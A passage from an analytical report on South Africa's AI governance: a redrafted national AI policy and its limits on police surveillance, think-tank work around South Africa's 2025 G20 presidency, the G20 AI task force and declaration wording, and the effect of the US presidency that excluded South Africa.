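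The draft would have reduced secrecy. The department wanted a human rights assessment for every AI system in government, and plain-language notices for the people these systems affect. Researchers like Kwet would have had much more information, and a person the police wrongly identified could have complained to the ombudsperson.

It would have done less for privacy in public places, because the department relied heavily on the Protection of Personal Information Act, which Kwet had already found weak on this point. An official at the Information Regulator told him that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public, and that surveillance for their safety served their own "legitimate interest". The official even considered constant filming acceptable if "intelligent" technology, the analysis software that Kwet feared most, reduced the amount of recording. The department promised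 to strengthen data protection law but did not mention this problem.

Human oversight wouldn't settle the matter either, because Kwet objected to the surveillance itself, whoever carries it out. Oversight is a good safeguard when a computer might refuse someone a loan without any person looking at the case, but a police control room already has people watching the screens.

Some parts of the draft could have allowed more surveillance. The monitoring centre was meant for public services such as clinics, not for street crime, but the draft also proposed combining data from different sources into a "complete security and activity view". It didn't explain whose activity this meant. One passage said that non-private data should be a public good, then added that local personal data should be one too. The draft also made the CSIR responsible for ensuring that AI is used ethically, although the CSIR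 had supplied Cmore to the Johannesburg centre and wouldn't discuss its use in policing. The expert panel could fix all of these problems with a few careful edits.

Even a well-written policy would not bind Johannesburg as Kwet wanted, because a policy is not a law. He thought South Africa needed new legislation and court cases. The proposal for an AI Act is therefore more relevant than the redraft to the bans he sought, because an Act could forbid facial recognition in public places or expressly allow it.

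## AI in South Africa's foreign policy and G20 presidency

South Africa had only the 2024 framework for AI at home when it chaired the G20, but it used the position to put AI on the agenda. A few rich countries and large companies make most of the decisions about AI, and African countries mostly buy the resulting products. As chair, South Africa could press for what African countries lack, such as computing power, data in local languages and a say in the rules.

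*From digital dependence to digital sovereignty*, a blog post by T20 South Africa on its website, argues that AI remains "something imported, not shaped, governed or owned" in much of the Global South, and that South Africa should use its G20 presidency to change this. SAIIA helped to run the think-tank side of the presidency, but it has never made this case as clearly or at length.

### Debt first, AI rarely

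SAIIA has worked on the G20 since 2012, when it helped found the T20 and began a research programme with the University of Pretoria. This work has mainly covered trade, tax, infrastructure finance and climate change. SAIIA says its research on illicit financial flows, such as money moved abroad to dodge tax or hide crime, informed the government's presentations to the G20 in 2016, but it does not claim a similar influence on AI.

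Neither of SAIIA's two general articles on South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency mentions AI. An editorial for *International Banker* covers debt, adaptation to climate change and illicit flows. *Africa's Moment*, published just before the November summit, covers debt, minerals, inequality and American opposition. Both carry SAIIA's usual disclaimer. Debt was an understandable priority. According to the editorial, 23 African countries spend more on servicing debt than on health or education, and governments in that position can't buy much computing power.

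AI did come up at two events. The Western Cape branch advertised Adheesh Budree's talk of 1 April 2025 with a notice that highlighted the new G20 task force on AI. SAIIA described the presidency there as a place where South Africa could "align its national priorities with global development goals" in trade and technology. This is about as close as the institute comes to saying that South Africa should use the G20 to shape AI. But the notice is publicity written before the talk, and it names no specific AI policy for South Africa to pursue.

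SAIIA's chief executive, Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, moderated the other event, a September 2025 panel at the World Trade Organization's public forum in Geneva. According to SAIIA's *Harnessing AI for Trade Amid Global Tariff Pressures* (2025), the speakers came from a start-up that applies AI to regulation, Togo's tax authority, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and a research institute for East and Southeast Asia. They discussed how AI could help monitor supply chains and cope with tariffs. These uses could be useful to African exporters, but the panel treated AI as a tool for trade and left aside who controls the technology.

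On the G20, Sidiropoulos mainly argues that Africa needs institutions that outlast any one presidency. When the African Union (AU) was seeking full membership, Sidiropoulos (2023) wrote that it would need technical capacity and a way to decide what its chair could say on behalf of so many countries. UNDP (2025) reported that in March 2025 she told African diplomats in Addis Ababa that the G20 was "not a once-off event" and called for investment in African capacity. Participants also proposed a permanent G20 Africa secretariat. The G20 has no secretariat of its own, so the work of one presidency can easily be lost under the next.

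*Empowering Africa's Voice within the G20* (Kachingwe, 2026), a SAIIA report on two later meetings in Dakar and Addis Ababa, took this further. Participants wanted the AU to choose two or three main demands a year and repeat them at every international meeting. They also wanted a coordinating body, an annual retreat and a "knowledge hub" to track what the G20 had promised. The report mentions AI once, as a tool for running the hub. Kachingwe also listed American priorities that African governments could link to their own demands, such as growth and affordable energy. The list left out new technology, one of the United States' three themes for 2026, which looks like a missed opportunity. With so few demands a year, though, the AU would probably choose debt relief over AI.

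### The T20's recommendations

The foreign ministry appointed three South African institutes to lead the T20: SAIIA, the Institute for Global Dialogue (associated with the University of South Africa), and the Institute for Pan-African Thought and Conversation at the University of Johannesburg. They invited 120 experts, set up five task forces and kept in touch with G20 officials during the year. In the G20 announcement of the appointment, Sidiropoulos said the T20 would try to "forge inclusive solutions and bridge geopolitical divides".

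The heads of all three institutes signed the preamble of the final communiqué by T20 South Africa (2025) with their titles, but the recommendations came from the task forces. AI was mainly the responsibility of the digital transformation task force, co-chaired by Alison Gillwald, the critic of the 4IR idea. Its membership list includes three people from the Institute for Global Dialogue and nobody from SAIIA. SAIIA helped to organise this work, but the recommendations are not necessarily its own positions.

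The task force explained digital exclusion much as Markowitz had. Its members wrote that governments usually respond by building infrastructure, while the limited African evidence increasingly pointed to prices, poor digital skills and language. Markowitz had drawn on Gillwald's survey work, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The task force also wanted the G20 to look at the whole AI supply chain, from mining to digital labour.

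They asked the G20 to:

- fund the basic digital statistics that most African countries lack
- support data rules that protect people's rights and spread the economic benefits of data more fairly
- put people first in digital public infrastructure, for example with offline and multilingual options
- strengthen the rights of platform workers, including transparency about the algorithms that monitor them
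- harmonise the rules on digital currencies

None of these is mainly about AI. AI appears chiefly under the data rules, where the members wanted dominant AI companies to be held accountable for the environmental harm caused by their growing demand for energy. This request was a late addition. T20 South Africa's *T20 High-Level Recommendations* (2025), which went to the G20 in June, included only the first three items on the list and did not mention AI's energy use.

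The request for statistics may be the most useful item, because a government that doesn't know who is offline, or why, can't tell whether an AI service will reach those people.

Research ICT Africa's *Reflections from the Think20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* introduces a separate piece by task force members on the debates and tensions behind the communiqué. The T20 also published briefs by individual authors. For example, T20 South Africa's *Transparency for Trust* (2025) proposes a standard for judging how transparent, inclusive and fair AI systems are. According to its disclaimer, the brief does not necessarily reflect the official position of the authors' organisations or the T20 secretariat, so it would be wrong to read it as SAIIA policy.

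### The G20 task force on AI

Governments discussed AI in a separate body, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development, which President Ramaphosa announced on 3 December 2024. This gave the subject a prominent place, since by 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups but only three task forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Harmse's *G20 Task Force Three* quotes the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, calling the task force "one of the cornerstones" of the presidency.

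Malatsi's deputy, Gungubele, set out the task force's aims at its third meeting, in Limpopo (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*). He wanted it to follow how every G20 working group, from tourism to health, dealt with AI, and to keep their language consistent. He hoped to leave "durable frameworks, not just declarations". He promised a technology policy assistance facility to help countries write AI policy, and an AI for Africa initiative, with a conference to present projects from all 54 African countries.

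Gungubele also spoke of contributing to a ministerial declaration, which would have needed every member's agreement, but the Cape Town meeting of 30 September 2025 ended with a chair's statement. The chairing country issues such a statement on its own authority, usually because members could not agree on a common text. It can record what a meeting discussed or supported, but it commits nobody and does not show who objected to what. SAIIA pointed out that even agreed G20 texts are voluntary and have no enforcement mechanism. Still, an agreed text shows that governments accepted the wording, and other members can remind them of it later.

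Several G20 groups produced only a chair's statement in 2025, and the United States took part in only some of the meetings. It isn't clear which members were reluctant to agree on AI.

The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) reports that the meeting affirmed each jurisdiction's right to develop and regulate AI within international law. The meeting also supported risk-based rules, greater use of AI in public services, and datasets in local and indigenous languages, with fair pay and respect for local ownership. Some members attended a workshop on deepfakes. An annex reports that the discussions encouraged technology companies to contribute to AI development in countries where they profit from data.

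South Africa thanked Research ICT Africa and the University of Pretoria as knowledge partners. It thanked the T20 as a group but did not name SAIIA. Research ICT Africa had also co-written the paper on data priorities with the AU and a UN technology office, so it was closer to the AI work than SAIIA was.

### What the leaders kept

Before the Johannesburg summit, President Trump said the United States would stay away and oppose any leaders' declaration. SAIIA warned in *Africa's Moment* that this would let one country veto weeks of negotiation by the others. The G20 (2025) issued a declaration on 22 November anyway. It carries more political weight than the chair's statement, but without the United States it lacked the full consensus the G20 normally relies on.

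The AI section has four paragraphs, and one of them is about Africa. Some of the September wording survived, some became weaker and some disappeared:

| Subject | Chair's statement, September | AI section of the declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Technology policy facility | The meeting "welcomed" it | Leaders "note" it |
| AI for Africa | The meeting "acknowledged" it | Leaders "welcome" its launch |
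| African access to computing power | "We will promote" it | "We encourage the promotion" of it |
| AI capabilities under African control | Voluntary contributions and long-term partnerships | The same |
| Each country's right to regulate AI | The meeting affirmed it | No mention |
| Contributions from technology companies | The annex encouraged them | No mention |

In diplomatic texts, "note" is weaker than "welcome" because it only acknowledges that something exists. The leaders therefore showed less support for the policy facility and slightly more for AI for Africa. The change on computing power matters more, because the September text's promise of action became only encouragement in the leaders' November text. Neither text includes a budget, target or deadline for AI in Africa.

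The T20's influence is hard to see in this section. The leaders listed data governance among many issues that need attention, but did not mention digital statistics or platform workers.

### The American presidency

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and narrowed the group's agenda. According to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, the United States dropped debt, development, inequality and climate change in favour of deregulation, energy and new technologies. Asianet Newsable reported that it set up a working group for each of these three themes and another for trade. None of these groups is a direct successor to South Africa's AI task force.

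AI is still on the agenda. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a book of articles by leaders and researchers, covers it under "innovation through technology". But the American themes suggest more interest in developing AI with fewer rules than in helping African countries build their own AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks between Trump and China's leader, which would leave little time to discuss Africa's shortage of computing power.

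South Africa has also been unable to defend its work from inside the G20. Before the first meeting of sherpas, the officials who negotiate for the leaders, Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the leaders' summit, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Imray (2026), in *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit*, traced the ban to a wider diplomatic falling-out since Trump returned to office. The United States also kept South Africa out of the sherpas' meeting. South Africa was missing from the April 2026 finance ministers' meeting and the official G20 website as well, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026).

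The policy facility and AI for Africa have better prospects than the task force because neither depends on the G20's host. UNESCO set up the facility, and the AU developed AI for Africa with the South African presidency. Both could continue without American approval, but they would need money, and the leaders called only for voluntary contributions to African AI.

G20 finance ministers made a firmer commitment on African finance, endorsing an Africa Engagement Framework with a roadmap to 2030. Its five pillars cover debt, public finances, borrowing costs, development banks and infrastructure, but not AI. Even this framework doesn't bind later presidencies, as Kachingwe acknowledged.

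South Africa's next chance comes in 2027, when the United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency. South Africa's ambassador to Washington, Roelf Meyer, said the country had "moved on" from Miami and was already talking to the British, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). The Center for Global Development has argued that other members will have to find ways to continue useful work that the United States abandons.

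### Can a country lead abroad without a policy at home?

Soon after Ramaphosa announced the task force, ISS African Futures argued that a fragmented approach at home would undermine South Africa's leadership abroad, because influence over AI rules depends on credibility. It blamed delays, poor coordination and disputes inside the coalition government. For example, when Malatsi tried to withdraw a broadcasting bill, the deputy president, from another party, effectively overruled him. Meanwhile, Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya already had AI strategies with goals and timelines.

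Some of the ISS's evidence is weak. It cited an index by the technology company Cisco that rated nearly 49% of South African organisations as poorly prepared to govern AI, but organisations' own preparations are little indication of the country's diplomatic influence. The other index it cited, from Oxford Insights, ranked South Africa second in sub-Saharan Africa, behind Mauritius.

The ISS wanted South Africa to speak up on AI even before it had a policy. It thought the task force could encourage more African countries to adopt data protection laws, which 36 already had. The ISS's *Artificial intelligence regulation in South Africa* both urgently called for local rules and described the G20 summit as an opportunity to address AI.

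The best reply to the ISS is that a G20 host gets its influence from holding the presidency. It chooses the themes, creates task forces and leads the drafting, whatever its laws at home. India and Brazil had no AI laws when they held the presidency in 2023 and 2024, although both had published national AI strategies. SAIIA's approach to the G20 also helps explain why a domestic law might not be essential. It draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that a subject reaches the agenda when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. South Africa could borrow proposals from others, and it did so from UNESCO, the AU and research institutes.

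The events of 2025 mostly support this reply. South Africa had no full AI policy, but it created the task force, helped launch two initiatives and got African computing needs into a leaders' declaration. A better policy at home would not have ended the American boycott. The withdrawal of the draft policy can't explain the limited results either, since it came five months after the summit.

The ISS argument is stronger for the years after the presidency, when South Africa no longer chairs the meetings and has to persuade others through its expertise and example. South Africa had promoted a facility to help governments write AI policy, but its own draft, produced by the department that had led the G20 work on AI, then collapsed because it cited sources that did not exist. The failure had more to do with competence than with law, so it also supports Sidiropoulos's point that African governments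 need lasting technical capacity.

On the timetable van Rooyen reported, the redraft still has to go through Cabinet and public comment, so South Africa will probably not have a national AI policy when the British G20 presidency begins. It can still ask for computing power and better African data, but it will find it harder to offer its own rules as a model when Rwanda has had an AI policy since 2023.
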